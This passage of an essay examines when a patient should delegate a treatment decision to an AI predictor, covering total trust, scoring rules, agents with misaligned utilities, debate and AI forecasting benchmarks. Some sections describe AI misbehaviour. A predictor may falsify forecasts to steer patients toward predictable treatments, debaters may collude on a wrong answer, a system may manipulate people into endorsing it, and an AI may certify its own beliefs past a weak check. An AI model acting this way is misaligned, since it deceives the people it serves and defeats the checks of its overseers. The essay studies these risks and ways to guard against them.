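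*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on a different problem, which is that many experts are modest, meaning they are less than certain that their own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. We can adapt the paper's two-state example to a hospital with two diagnostic models, A and B. The patient wants to rely on the more reliable model but doesn't know which it is, so she gives each a 0.5 probability of being the more reliable one. In this example, "the predictor" means whichever model is more reliable.

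| | Probability that A is more reliable | Probability that B is more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The predictor, if it is Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The predictor, if it is Model B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If she learns that the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that Model A is more reliable, she can infer that the predictor is Model A, because only Model A gives that figure. She can then be certain that Model A is more reliable, but Reflection would put her at 0.9. The same conflict arises with every modest expert, because supposing that a particular model is the expert removes the doubt contained in that model's own probabilities. So nobody can reflect a predictor that they think may be modest.

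She would still do well to rely on this predictor. Take any choice between two options where one is better if A is more reliable and the other is better if B is. The options tie at some probability that A is more reliable. If that probability is between 0.2 and 0.9, an assistant that uses the predictor's figures picks the right option in both states. Otherwise, the assistant picks the option she would have picked at 0.5, so she loses nothing in either case. On a bet that pays 1 for naming the more reliable model and costs 1 for naming the other, she expects 0 from her own choice and 1 from the assistant's.

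Some philosophers have tried to save reflection by weakening it to New Reflection, under which she should adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. This works in the hospital example, but it also allows her to defer to a predictor that always favours the wrong answer. Suppose each model gives only 0.2 probability to being the more reliable one. If a model learned that it was, it would be certain of that, and so would she if she learned the same thing, so the principle holds. But an assistant using the predictor's probabilities would lose every even-money bet on which model is better.

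### Total trust

Under the definition Dorst and colleagues propose, a person defers to a predictor if, whatever the decision, she would be at least as happy to have it made with the predictor's probabilities as with her own. Her utilities are used in both cases, so this definition extends the proviso in Demski's rule to every decision she could face.

They then looked for a condition on her beliefs that would be equivalent to this preference. The condition they found is total trust:

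E_H(X | E_B(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Here X is anything that has a numerical value in each state, such as the size of a tumour or the utility of an operation. E_H(X) is her estimate of X, calculated from her probabilities in the same way as an expected utility, and E_B(X) is the predictor's estimate. If she learns that the predictor's estimate is at least t, the condition requires hers to be at least t too. Applying the condition to −X gives the same requirement with "at most" in place of "at least". In the hospital example, her probability for A becomes 1 when she learns that the predictor gives A at least 0.9. Total trust lets her go further than the predictor in this way, but reflection does not.

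The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and the person's own utilities guide the choice. Under these conditions, a person totally trusts the predictor if and only if, in every decision, she prefers to delegate to it or is indifferent.

For a choice between two options the argument is short. Let X be the utility of operating minus the utility of waiting. An assistant with the predictor's probabilities operates if E_B(X) is at least 0 and waits otherwise. If the patient totally trusts the predictor, then on learning that E_B(X) is at least 0 she would also estimate X at 0 or more, so she would be content with an operation. On learning that it is below 0, she would be content to wait. She therefore expects no loss from handing the choice over. (With more than two options the proof takes more work.)

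The theorem also holds in the other direction: if total trust fails for some quantity X, there is a decision she would not delegate. Suppose that on learning that the predictor's estimate of X is 10 or more, she would estimate it at only 7. If the assistant has to choose between X and a sure payment just under 10, it will take X whenever the predictor's estimate is 10 or more. She expects only 7 in those cases, so she would rather always take the sure payment than delegate the choice.

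In general, the condition has to cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities. Dorst had conjectured that it would be enough for the person to follow the predictor's lead on every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones ("if p, then how likely is q?"). The group found a counterexample by computer. It has three states, to which the person gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so she values it at −0.26. The predictor's estimate of the bet is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, so an assistant using its figures always accepts. An assistant that tested her trust with yes-or-no questions alone would wrongly conclude that she would want it to accept. Yes-or-no questions are enough when there are only two relevant states, as in the patient's decision (aggressive or not aggressive).

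Dorst and colleagues also worked out which predictors anyone could totally trust. Their characterisation has two parts:

- The person's probabilities must be a weighted average of the ones she thinks the predictor may have. A patient at 0.2 who expects a report of either 0.3 or 0.6 fails this test. She already knows that the report will be at least 0.3, so if she totally trusted the predictor she would be at 0.3 or more by now.
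- Each set of probabilities that the predictor may have must be a weighted average of two things: what it would become on learning that it was the expert's, and the other sets that it leaves open. Model A's 0.9 passes, because it is seven-eighths of certainty plus one-eighth of Model B's 0.2. The predictor that is always on the wrong side fails. Its 0.2 would have to be an average of 1 and 0.8.

An assistant can apply the first test fairly easily by asking the patient what probability she expects the predictor to report and comparing the answer with her own.

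### Expected accuracy

We naturally prefer someone else's probabilities when we expect them to be more accurate than our own. How accurate they are depends on how we grade them, and some ways of grading reward dishonesty. If the penalty is the distance between a forecast and the truth, counting the truth as 1 or 0, a forecaster who believes 0.6 does best to report 1. A proper scoring rule gives an honest report the best expected score. The best known is the Brier score, the square of that distance, so lower scores are better. In the hospital example, the patient's 0.5 scores 0.25 in either state. The predictor scores 0.01 if it is Model A and 0.04 if it is Model B, so the patient expects it to score 0.025.

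Dorst and colleagues proved that a person totally trusts a predictor's estimate of a quantity exactly when she expects that estimate to be at least as accurate as her own under every proper scoring rule for estimates of that quantity. They also show that a better expected score on one such rule, the Brier score, does not guarantee total trust. Proper rules differ in how heavily they penalise errors at different points on the scale, and decisions differ in the probability at which the best option changes. A predictor can therefore be accurate overall but inaccurate near the probability that matters for a particular choice.

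They take this as some reason to accept many measures of accuracy. Other philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only correct measure. If that is right, a person can reasonably expect a predictor to be more accurate than she is and still refuse to let it guide some of her decisions.

### The patient's case

As before, the patient expects the predictor to report either 0.6, with probability 0.2, or 0.1, with probability 0.8. What she should want depends on how likely she would consider an aggressive tumour after hearing each report. Because her current probability is 0.2, her probability after one report determines her probability after the other. Always waiting is worth 84 to her, and she expects her own probability of 0.2 to get a Brier score of 0.16.

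| What a report of 0.6 means to her | What a report of 0.1 means to her | Value of delegating | Predictor's expected Brier score | Does she totally trust it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 88.4 | 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.45 | 0.1375 | 86.3 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.1625 | 84.9 | 0.17 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 83.5 | 0.19 | No |

A patient may think the predictor is too cautious, so that when it gives a probability of 0.6, the right figure is 0.8. She does not reflect the predictor, because she would not adopt its figures as her own. But she still totally trusts it, and she gains even more from decisions based on its probabilities than a patient who would adopt its figures.

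If she thinks the real chance is 0.25 when the predictor reports 0.6, she should refuse to delegate. At 0.25, operating is worth 77.5 to her and waiting is worth 80, so she expects to lose 2.5 each time the assistant operates after that report. She expects such a report one time in five, so delegating lowers her expected utility by 0.5.

The cases in between show that a single score can mislead in both directions. If she takes a report of 0.6 to mean a probability of 0.45, she expects the predictor to beat her on the Brier score. But suppose she must also decide whether to take a drug that is worth 10 to her if the tumour is aggressive and −10 if it is not. On a report of 0.6, the assistant would give her the drug, which she expects to be worth −1. If she takes 0.6 to mean 0.35, she expects the predictor to score worse than she does, yet she expects to gain 0.9 by using its probabilities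 to decide whether to operate.

For the choice about the operation, then, she needs to believe only that when the predictor reports 0.6, the chance is above 2/7, the point at which operating and waiting tie. She doesn't need to trust the predictor totally or expect it to be more accurate than she is. An assistant can check this by asking her, "If this model gave a probability of 0.6, would you think the chance was higher than about 0.29?"

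### Trusting a predictor on one question

Trust on a question is broader than trust on a single decision and narrower than trust on everything. For example, people rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about their diet. Total trust on a question covers only the quantities that its answer determines, and delegation on a question covers only the decisions whose results depend on its answer.

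The post *Local Trust*, which draws on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives an example of a forecaster who is sure of her own expertise but slightly overconfident:

| Forecast of rain | How often she makes it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Someone who knows these figures puts the overall chance of rain at 40%. She doesn't reflect the forecaster, because on hearing a forecast of 75% she would put the chance at 70%. But if she learned only that the forecast was 75% or higher, she would put it at exactly 75%, because it always rains after a forecast of 100%, which raises the average. She totally trusts the forecaster about rain, and would let the forecaster make any bet about it for her.

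A bet that wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 72%. At 40%, the person would decline it and get 0. The forecaster would accept it at 75% and at 100%. The bet is worth −2 when she forecasts 75% and 28 when she forecasts 100%, so delegating is worth 1.2 on average. A person who could hear the forecast and correct it before deciding would accept only when the forecast is 100%, and would expect to gain about 1.87.

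This is why the trust has to be local. If the bet were changed so that it was cancelled unless the forecast was 75%, the forecaster would still accept it, but the person would expect to lose 2 whenever it went ahead. The result of this bet depends on the forecast as well as the rain, and the forecaster is an expert on rain but not on her own forecasts.

It also limits what the theorem can justify. Total trust supports her deciding in advance to use the predictor's figures, whatever they turn out to be. It doesn't show that each figure is the best one to use once it is known. If an assistant knows that she would correct 75% to 70%, it has no good reason to use 75% in the calculation.

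In 2021 Dorst and colleagues had a full theorem only for trust on every question. For a single question, they had shown that a person who prefers to delegate every decision on it totally trusts the predictor on it, and they conjectured the converse. The patient's case doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the only options are to operate or wait, and the short argument about two options also works for a single question.

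### When the assistant has the wrong utilities

All of this assumes that the assistant uses the person's real utilities. Suppose it has three of the patient's four utilities right but is wrong about the 70 that she gives to an operation on an aggressive tumour. If it uses u instead, it operates whenever the predictor's probability is above 20/u. With a predictor that reports 0.6 or 0.1, the assistant makes the right choice for any u from 34 to 100, which leaves room for a serious misunderstanding of her values. If the predictor could also report 0.3, an assistant that set u at 60 would wait when it should operate.

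Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) turn this contrast into a general result in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They ask when a person should let an agent choose for her if she is uncertain about its utilities as well as its probabilities, and both may differ from hers.

The conditions for universal delegation, which means handing over any decision at all, are severe. Whenever she would strictly prefer one course of action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must strictly prefer it too. The proof uses a single disagreement to construct a decision that she shouldn't delegate. Suppose that, with a certain combination of beliefs and utilities, the agent would choose b where she would want a. We can construct two options that have identical results unless the agent has that combination, in which case one amounts to a and the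 other to b. Delegating this choice can only hurt her.

The construction assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, and that the person can face options that combine any two courses of action in this way. The proof also assumes that the agent may break ties either way, and that the person prefers one guaranteed outcome to another. People seldom face such a wide range of options. A patient will never face a treatment whose effects depend on her assistant's exact state of mind, so the theorem is better evidence against granting the assistant blanket authority than against any grant she is likely to make.

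Much larger differences are tolerable when a person delegates in only one context. Herrmann and colleagues give an example where the difference is in beliefs. A ticket pays one dollar if it rains, and the person thinks rain is as likely as not. The agent's probability of rain will be either 0.6 or 0.4, and she considers the agent so underconfident that 0.6 would convince her that it will rain and 0.4 would convince her that it won't. She should let the agent decide whether to buy the ticket, whatever its price. But if the ticket costs 90 cents and she learns that the agent's probability is 0.6, she would want to buy it and the agent would not.

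### A better-informed agent with the wrong values

The same paper has a small worked example in which an agent knows more than the person but wants something slightly different. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. She could also let Bob decide. Bob sees one value that is not in the box, which leaves him with two possibilities. But his payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, with equal chances.

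Left to herself, Alice opens the box and expects 2, or 24/12. Bob's behaviour depends on which way his payoff is shifted:

- If it is 4 higher, he always opens the box, whatever he has seen. Alice expects 24/12, the same as without him.
- If it is 3 lower, he opens the box only when he knows that it doesn't contain −5. Alice expects 22/12.

Her expected payoff from delegating is 23/12, slightly less than the 24/12 she can get alone. If Bob had shared her payoffs exactly, his extra information would have raised her expected payoff by 4/12, to 28/12. The difference in their values lowers it by 5/12, which is more than the information adds.

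Herrmann and colleagues also conclude that Alice should not delegate, but they make the margin look much larger than it is. They score each decision-maker by the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from right ones, so a lower score is better. They print a gain of 32/12 for Bob, but the entries in their table of the twelve possible cases add up to 43/12. (If only correct openings count as gains, as in their formal definition, the figure is 33/12.) With losses of 21/12, Bob's score from the table is −22/12, not the −11/12 given in the paper, and Alice's is −24/12. The conference version, which Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) published under the same title, still has the total of 32/12.

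In a second example, the choice of method changes the conclusion. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. Alice would leave it closed and get nothing. Bob again sees one value that is not in the box, and he judges each amount by its square root, keeping the minus sign for a loss. He charges Alice 50 dollars. Herrmann and colleagues recommend that she delegate, because Bob's score is better. But his decisions earn her only about 22.92 dollars on average before the fee, so she would lose about 27 dollars on average after paying him. Their method counts an avoided loss as a gain, although Alice receives nothing when the box stays closed. Delegating would be worthwhile at any fee below 22.92 dollars, even though Bob sometimes takes a gamble that Alice would reject.

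Unlike Demski's rule, the paper also considers that an agent may have access to options that the person lacks. In its third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice faces one of three boxes at random and Bob faces one of five, where the extra two contain only gains. Alice expects about 0.67 on her own and 1.9 if Bob acts for her, so she could pay him up to about 1.23 and still benefit. Similarly, an assistant that can find a clinical trial a patient has never heard of might be worth using even if its probabilities were no better than hers. Wider access can also do harm if it adds options that are worse for her than any she had before.

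### One reason among others

Philosophers have debated whether anyone should let an expert's opinion replace their own, as the trusted-predictor rule does with probabilities. *Making sense of epistemic authority*, a 2025 survey of that debate, credits Linda Zagzebski with the idea that an authority's testimony should replace a person's existing evidence. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, and the survey notes that it has drawn criticism.

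Lange (2026), in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, takes the opposing view. Lange accepts Sedlakova and colleagues' argument that conversational AI can't meet the conditions for trust in therapy. But patients will treat its output as a reason to believe things anyway, so Lange asks how much weight they should give it. Lange argues that they should treat the output as one reason among others, weigh it in proportion to the system's demonstrated reliability, and recognise that other evidence can defeat it.

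Suppose, for example, that the patient knows she has an inherited trait that is five times as common among people whose tumours are not aggressive, and the predictor's 0.6 doesn't account for it. If the trait and the scan are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule lowers the 0.6 to about 0.23. Waiting is then worth 81.5 to her and operating 77.7. An assistant that used the original 0.6 would choose to operate because it ignored what she knew about the trait.

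This doesn't conflict with the theorem about total trust, which compares the predictor's probabilities with the ones she has before hearing them. *Local Trust* ranks three probabilities from the point of view of someone who totally trusts a doctor. Her own probability after hearing the doctor's is best, the doctor's is second, and the one she started with is last. If she reflects the doctor, her probability after hearing the doctor's is the same as the doctor's.

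So Lange's position is a good reason to prefer a corrected figure where the assistant can get one, but this can be difficult. If the person's 0.2 rests on a family history that the predictor has already taken into account, combining the two figures would count that history twice. Lange's proportional weight is also not a formula, so the assistant would have to find out how strongly she thinks each piece of evidence bears on the tumour, and many people couldn't say. The choice depends mainly on whether she has information that the predictor lacks. If she has none, the predictor's own figure is a sensible default.

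### Endorsement, and trust between imperfect reasoners

Demski has his own term for the relation between a person and a predictor she would follow. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, he says that Alice endorses Bob's beliefs if she expects that, on learning them, she would adopt them:

P_Alice(x | P_Bob(x) = p) = p

This is reflection, but she can endorse Bob on one question without endorsing him on others. Demski extends the definition to estimates, including estimates of how good an outcome is, and to decisions. Alice endorses Bob's decision if she would copy his best guess about which option has the highest utility. Endorsement of decisions is the most relevant kind for the patient, who can endorse the predictor's decision without endorsing its probabilities. If she thinks the probability is really 0.45 when the predictor reports 0.6, she would reject the figure but still copy the choice to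 operate.

Demski qualifies the word "expects". In textbook Bayesian reasoning, the formula determines what Alice will believe once she hears from Bob. Demski favours a looser theory in which it predicts her response only on average. She may react in a way she didn't foresee, perhaps because she hadn't imagined the situation vividly enough, and he doesn't consider that irrational in itself. For example, a patient could sincerely approve the use of any well-tested model, then be told a probability of 0.6 and not believe it.

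People can also be wrong to endorse something, and Demski warns against building an AI to maximise endorsement. Such a system would learn to predict what people endorse and search for whatever they would endorse most, and he expects it would end up exploiting flaws in their judgement. He therefore distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, by which he means what people ought to endorse. He doubts that a simple theory of legitimacy exists, and suggests that people and AI systems would have to keep improving their understanding of it together. He does rule out some things as illegitimate, such as trust that an AI has gained by manipulating people. The trusted-predictor rule needs the same exclusion, because otherwise an assistant could meet its condition by talking the patient into preferring the predictor's probabilities.

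The theorems are also limited because they describe people who have already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. A real patient can't list every report a predictor might make and say how each would change her mind, and a much more capable predictor may reach conclusions she couldn't have anticipated. According to *Abram Demski*, a project page from the research training programme MATS, Demski is studying trust between reasoners with limited computing power. He models them as logical inductors, idealised reasoners that keep improving their probabilities, including those for mathematical claims they haven't yet proved or refuted. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents the progress of AI, and he wants to know when the human one should come to trust the AI one.

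## Checking that the predictor deserves the trust

The patient benefits from handing over the choice only if a report of 0.6 means the chance is above 2/7 (about 0.286), the point at which operating and waiting are equally good. So far we have considered only whether she believes this, but the assistant also needs evidence that she is right.

### The predictor's record

The most direct evidence is what happened to earlier patients. Suppose the hospital finds 50 past tumours that the predictor rated near 0.6, and 24 of them proved aggressive. A calibrated predictor would have had about 30, so this one looks overconfident. But the observed rate of 0.48 is still well above 0.286, the probability above which operating is better. At 0.48, operating is worth 75.2 to the patient and waiting is worth 61.6, so she should still accept the operation even though she should reject the predictor's figure.

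The fifty cases are stronger evidence for the operation than for the claim that the predictor is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated predictor would do this badly or worse about 6% of the time by chance. If the true share of aggressive tumours in this group were only 2/7, a count of 24 or more would come up about 0.3% of the time. A smaller record could easily leave it unclear whether the operation is the better choice for her. Four aggressive tumours in ten cases, for example, would fit a true share from about 0.17 to 0.69, a range that includes the share at which the two choices tie.

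The count's reliability also depends on how the hospital learned the outcomes. Suppose the hospital can learn whether a tumour was aggressive only by removing it. The predictor had rated 100 tumours near 0.6, and surgeons removed the 50 that worried them most, of which 24 proved aggressive. If 4 of the other 50 are aggressive, the true share is 28 in 100. That is below the tie, so a patient who knows only that the predictor reported 0.6 should wait. An assistant that relied on "24 of 50" without checking how those 50 were chosen would wrongly recommend surgery.

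Even a useless predictor can be calibrated. If a fifth of all tumours are aggressive, a program that gives every patient 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about this patient's tumour in particular. A proper scoring rule distinguishes such a program from a more informative one. The program would have an average Brier score of 0.16, while one that correctly sorted the same patients into groups at 0.6 and 0.1 would have a better score of 0.12. Because the score averages over all reports, the assistant still has to check the cases near 0.6 separately.

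### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Even when outcomes take years to arrive or the predictor is too new to have a track record, the assistant can test whether the predictor's answers are consistent. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.6 that a tumour is aggressive and, when asked separately, 0.75 that it is not. The assistant would choose surgery based on the first answer and waiting based on the second. It can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about tumours, because the two probabilities should add up to 1.

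Less obvious conflicts also matter. Suppose the predictor gives 0.6 that the tumour is aggressive, 0.5 that it will spread if it is aggressive, and 0.4 that it is aggressive and will spread. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the predictor were willing to bet at its own probabilities, someone could make a certain profit from it with three tickets, each worth 1 if it wins:

| What happens | Sell it a ticket on "aggressive and spreads" at 0.40 | Buy a ticket on "spreads", refunded if not aggressive, at 0.50 | Buy half a ticket on "aggressive" at 0.60 a ticket | Total |
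|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, spreads | −0.60 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Aggressive, doesn't spread | +0.40 | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Not aggressive | +0.40 | 0 | −0.30 | +0.10 |

The size of the certain profit is a measure of how inconsistent the predictor is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) compared measures of this kind with the Brier scores of a range of AI forecasters. Two of the checks, both about conditional probabilities, correlated strongly with accuracy. This is useful because anyone can run them on the day of the forecast. (The same paper warns that even Brier scores can mislead when one compares language models, since a stronger model may score worse if its training data ends earlier.)

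However, a correlation across forecasters is weak evidence about a particular one. A predictor could pass every check while always overstating the danger by the same rule. Developers could also train a model to give consistent answers without making it better informed, and the correlation might then disappear. Passing the checks is therefore only a modest reason to trust a predictor, although failing one is a good reason for distrust.

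Another option is debate, in which AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a person who can't work out the answer herself, in the hope that a false claim is easier to attack than a true one. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a version in which every debater knows the truth. The debaters commit to answers one after another, each having heard the earlier ones. If they all agree, the person has to accept their answer. If they disagree, they present evidence over many rounds, the person picks an answer, and a randomly chosen supporter of that answer gets the credit. Each debater mainly wants the credit, but also cares slightly whether the person ends up right.

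With two possible answers, the outcome depends on whether the number of debaters is even or odd:

| | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Truth slightly easier to argue for, debaters slightly prefer the person to be wrong | All tell the truth | All give the wrong answer |
| Truth slightly harder to argue for, debaters slightly prefer the person to be right | All give the wrong answer | All tell the truth |

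With three debaters who would slightly rather mislead her, the third can make either answer win if the first two disagree. It shares the credit with one other debater either way, so it chooses the wrong answer. The others foresee this, so all three give the wrong answer from the start. With four such debaters, the true answer wins a two-two split because it is easier to argue for. If two of the first three have lied, the fourth can share the credit with one debater by telling the truth or with two by lying, so it tells the truth. The others foresee this too, so they tell the truth from the start.

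These results assume debaters who know the answer and predict each other perfectly, so they don't directly apply to a predictor that reports 0.6 because it doesn't know whether the tumour is aggressive. The results are still a good reason not to treat unanimous agreement as proof. A person who doubted a unanimous answer could run the debate again with one more debater. Under the model's assumptions, the debaters would then all give the opposite answer, although she still wouldn't know which answer to believe.

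### How AI forecasters compare with people

An assistant might use a general-purpose AI forecaster as its predictor, and these systems have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly comparisons between bots and professional forecasters, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better in all four, significantly so in three, and their lead was larger in the last comparison than in the first. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that professionals still led, and projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027.

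The gap seems to have closed sooner than that. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's benchmark, and superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants.

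There are serious objections to the claim of parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024, so the humans have had no chance to improve. Good Judgment's business is human superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but it is right about the comparison. *Tetlock Among the Machines (2026)*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, concedes that recent tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

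Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price along with the question. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compares their forecasts with that price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026, 442 scored worse than the price on the market questions, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. Where a good market exists, an assistant may do as well by copying its price as by running a model.

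Most of this evidence concerns public questions with clear answers within months, and the patient may need a different kind of forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but lists kinds of forecast where that is unproven. One is the conditional forecast, such as how likely she is to be well in five years if she has the operation. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the author thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

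Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer her question, which is how the operation would affect someone in her condition. If surgeons mostly operate on the sickest patients, people who have the operation may do worse than people who wait, even though the operation helps them. Forecasts of effects are hard to test because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the difference. That might show how much worse AIs are at causal questions than at ordinary ones, but generalising from the game to surgery would be a large step.

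### Forecasts that steer the choice

The patient's choice of treatment doesn't affect whether her tumour is aggressive. As long as somebody eventually learns whether it is, whichever treatment she chooses, a predictor gets its best expected score by being honest. Forecasts of how well each treatment would work are different, because she will have only one and nobody can grade the forecast for the other.

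Suppose treatment A has a 0.7 chance of success and treatment B has a 0.1 chance. The predictor has both probabilities, and the assistant picks the treatment with the higher forecast. An honest forecast of p has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 for A and 0.09 for B. If the predictor reports a false 0.05 for A and an honest 0.1 for B, the patient gets B, and her chance of success falls from 0.7 to 0.1. The predictor's expected error also falls, from 0.21 to 0.09, since the false forecast for A adds no error when nobody tries A.

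In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives an example of the same kind with a logarithmic score. He credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that when a single predictor advises someone who always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the person learns and takes the best action.

A predictor may have motives other than predictability. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who hires one of two developers on the advice of prediction markets, which reward experts for improving the current forecast. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks the right figures are 70% and 80% can improve only the forecast for A, and earns from doing so only if the manager hires A, so the expert pretends that B is incompetent.

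This can happen without the predictor scheming. Hudson lists several routes, including a model searching for the prediction with the best expected score and competition selecting for such predictions. For example, a hospital that gave its contract each year to the supplier with the best accuracy figures would favour suppliers whose models steered patients towards predictable treatments, even if nobody intended it.

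Chen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The person who decides picks at random among all the actions, giving each at least some chance, and then divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action taken. In the treatment example, let the assistant give the patient the better-looking treatment nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. An honest predictor's expected penalty is

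0.9 × (0.21 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30

The probabilities cancel out, so the predictor can't improve its score by changing which treatment is likely. A report of 0.05 for A now carries an expected penalty of about 0.63 for that forecast alone, however rarely the assistant picks A. Chen and colleagues also proved that if any action has no chance of being taken, no scoring method of this kind makes honesty the single best policy, so the randomness is unavoidable.

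Choosing at random is a serious drawback for a patient. One time in ten she receives a treatment that everyone thinks is worse, which lowers her average chance of success from 0.7 to 0.64. The assistant could cut the random choices to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score for each one by a thousand. The most it might have to pay an expert grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a bad action at random, and that training an AI with tiny probabilities requires enormous amounts of data. A clinical trial is an exception because it already assigns treatments at random for other good reasons.

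Several proposals avoid random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets (2023)* suggests asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for the consequences of the actions. For example, the predictor could forecast the result of a laboratory test that the patient will have under either treatment and that everyone will see. The assistant could then always choose the treatment that looks best, though the quality of its choice would depend on how closely the test is related to her recovery.

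The assistant could also ask the predictor for a recommendation instead of probabilities. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes rewards under which a single expert earns the most by recommending the best action. This works for anyone who maximises an expected value. An assistant that has the patient's utilities could reward the predictor in proportion to how well things turn out for her. But any mistake in those utilities would become part of the predictor's goal, and the patient would have no probabilities to compare with a record.

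Hudson's own solution is to have two predictors compete. Each forecasts the outcome of both treatments, and its score is its accuracy minus the other's. The assistant believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one predictor reports 0.05 for treatment A while the other honestly reports 0.7, the assistant chooses A, and the dishonest predictor's expected error is about 0.42 higher than its rival's. Neither predictor gains by steering the patient to a treatment whose outcome is easier to predict, since that would help both equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the person takes the best action, and reports that in a toy environment this kind of training could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned. The basic proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If both make the same mistake, they tie, and the assistant learns nothing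 from their agreement.

None of these methods deals with a predictor that has a stake in which treatment the patient gets, apart from its score, perhaps because its maker sells surgical equipment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts (2011)* proposes scoring rules for such experts. The rules compensate the expert for what it loses when the decision goes against it, which restores its reason to be honest, even about whether the tumour is aggressive. But somebody has to know roughly how much the expert stands to lose, and a company has little reason to reveal that.

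### When the assistant runs the check itself

The patient is unlikely to do any of this herself. A clause Demski added to his rule lets her state the conditions under which she would trust a predictor and leave the assistant to check whether they hold. How useful this is depends on what the assistant misses.

Suppose the conditions hold in 90% of cases, and deferring to the predictor in those cases gains her 4.4, as in the earlier example (88.4 − 84). In the other 10%, something is badly wrong, such as the software having mixed up two patients' scans, and deferring loses her 50. The assistant's check passes 95% of the good cases. When a case fails the check, the assistant follows her own probabilities, so she neither gains nor loses.

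| Bad cases that pass the check | Average gain over all cases | Average gain when the assistant defers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| 100% | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| No check, always defer | −1.0 | −1.0 |

If the check passes a fifth of the bad cases, the arrangement works well. If it passes all of them, she would be better off without a predictor. She would even be slightly better off with no check, because such a check only rejects a few good cases. With these numbers, the arrangement helps her as long as the check passes fewer than about 75% of bad cases.

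A check can miss nearly all of the predictor's failures if the checker and the predictor fail together. They may be copies of one model, share training data or read the same corrupted file. If the check misses every failure with a shared cause and a fifth of the rest, deferring to the predictor is worthwhile only when shared causes account for less than about 69% of failures. Adding an equally good and completely independent checker would raise the average gain from 2.8 to 3.4, but adding a copy of the first would not raise it at all.

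The hospital can estimate how often the assistant misses faults by planting some and counting how many it catches. Even if it caught 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The larger difficulty is choosing which faults to plant. People plant the ones they can think of, which may not include those that the assistant and the predictor both miss. The hospital would do well to base at least part of the check on something outside both systems, such as a pathologist's records.

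In *Policy Alignment*, Demski describes a case in which the AI must decide on a plan that looks very good by its own beliefs and very bad by the humans', with no time to test who is right. If the AI may certify its own beliefs, a mistaken certificate would allow the plan to go ahead. A cautious assistant could ask for stronger evidence when certifying itself and when the loss from a mistake is large. In the example above, if the possible loss were 200 instead of 50, even the check that misses only a fifth of bad cases would lower her expected utility.

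### How well people's trust follows accuracy

If the patient judges the predictor herself, it matters how people respond to evidence about a machine's accuracy. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 participants, who worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to fix its accuracy on each task. In each of the 7,200 trials, the participant either accepted the AI's output or acted independently.

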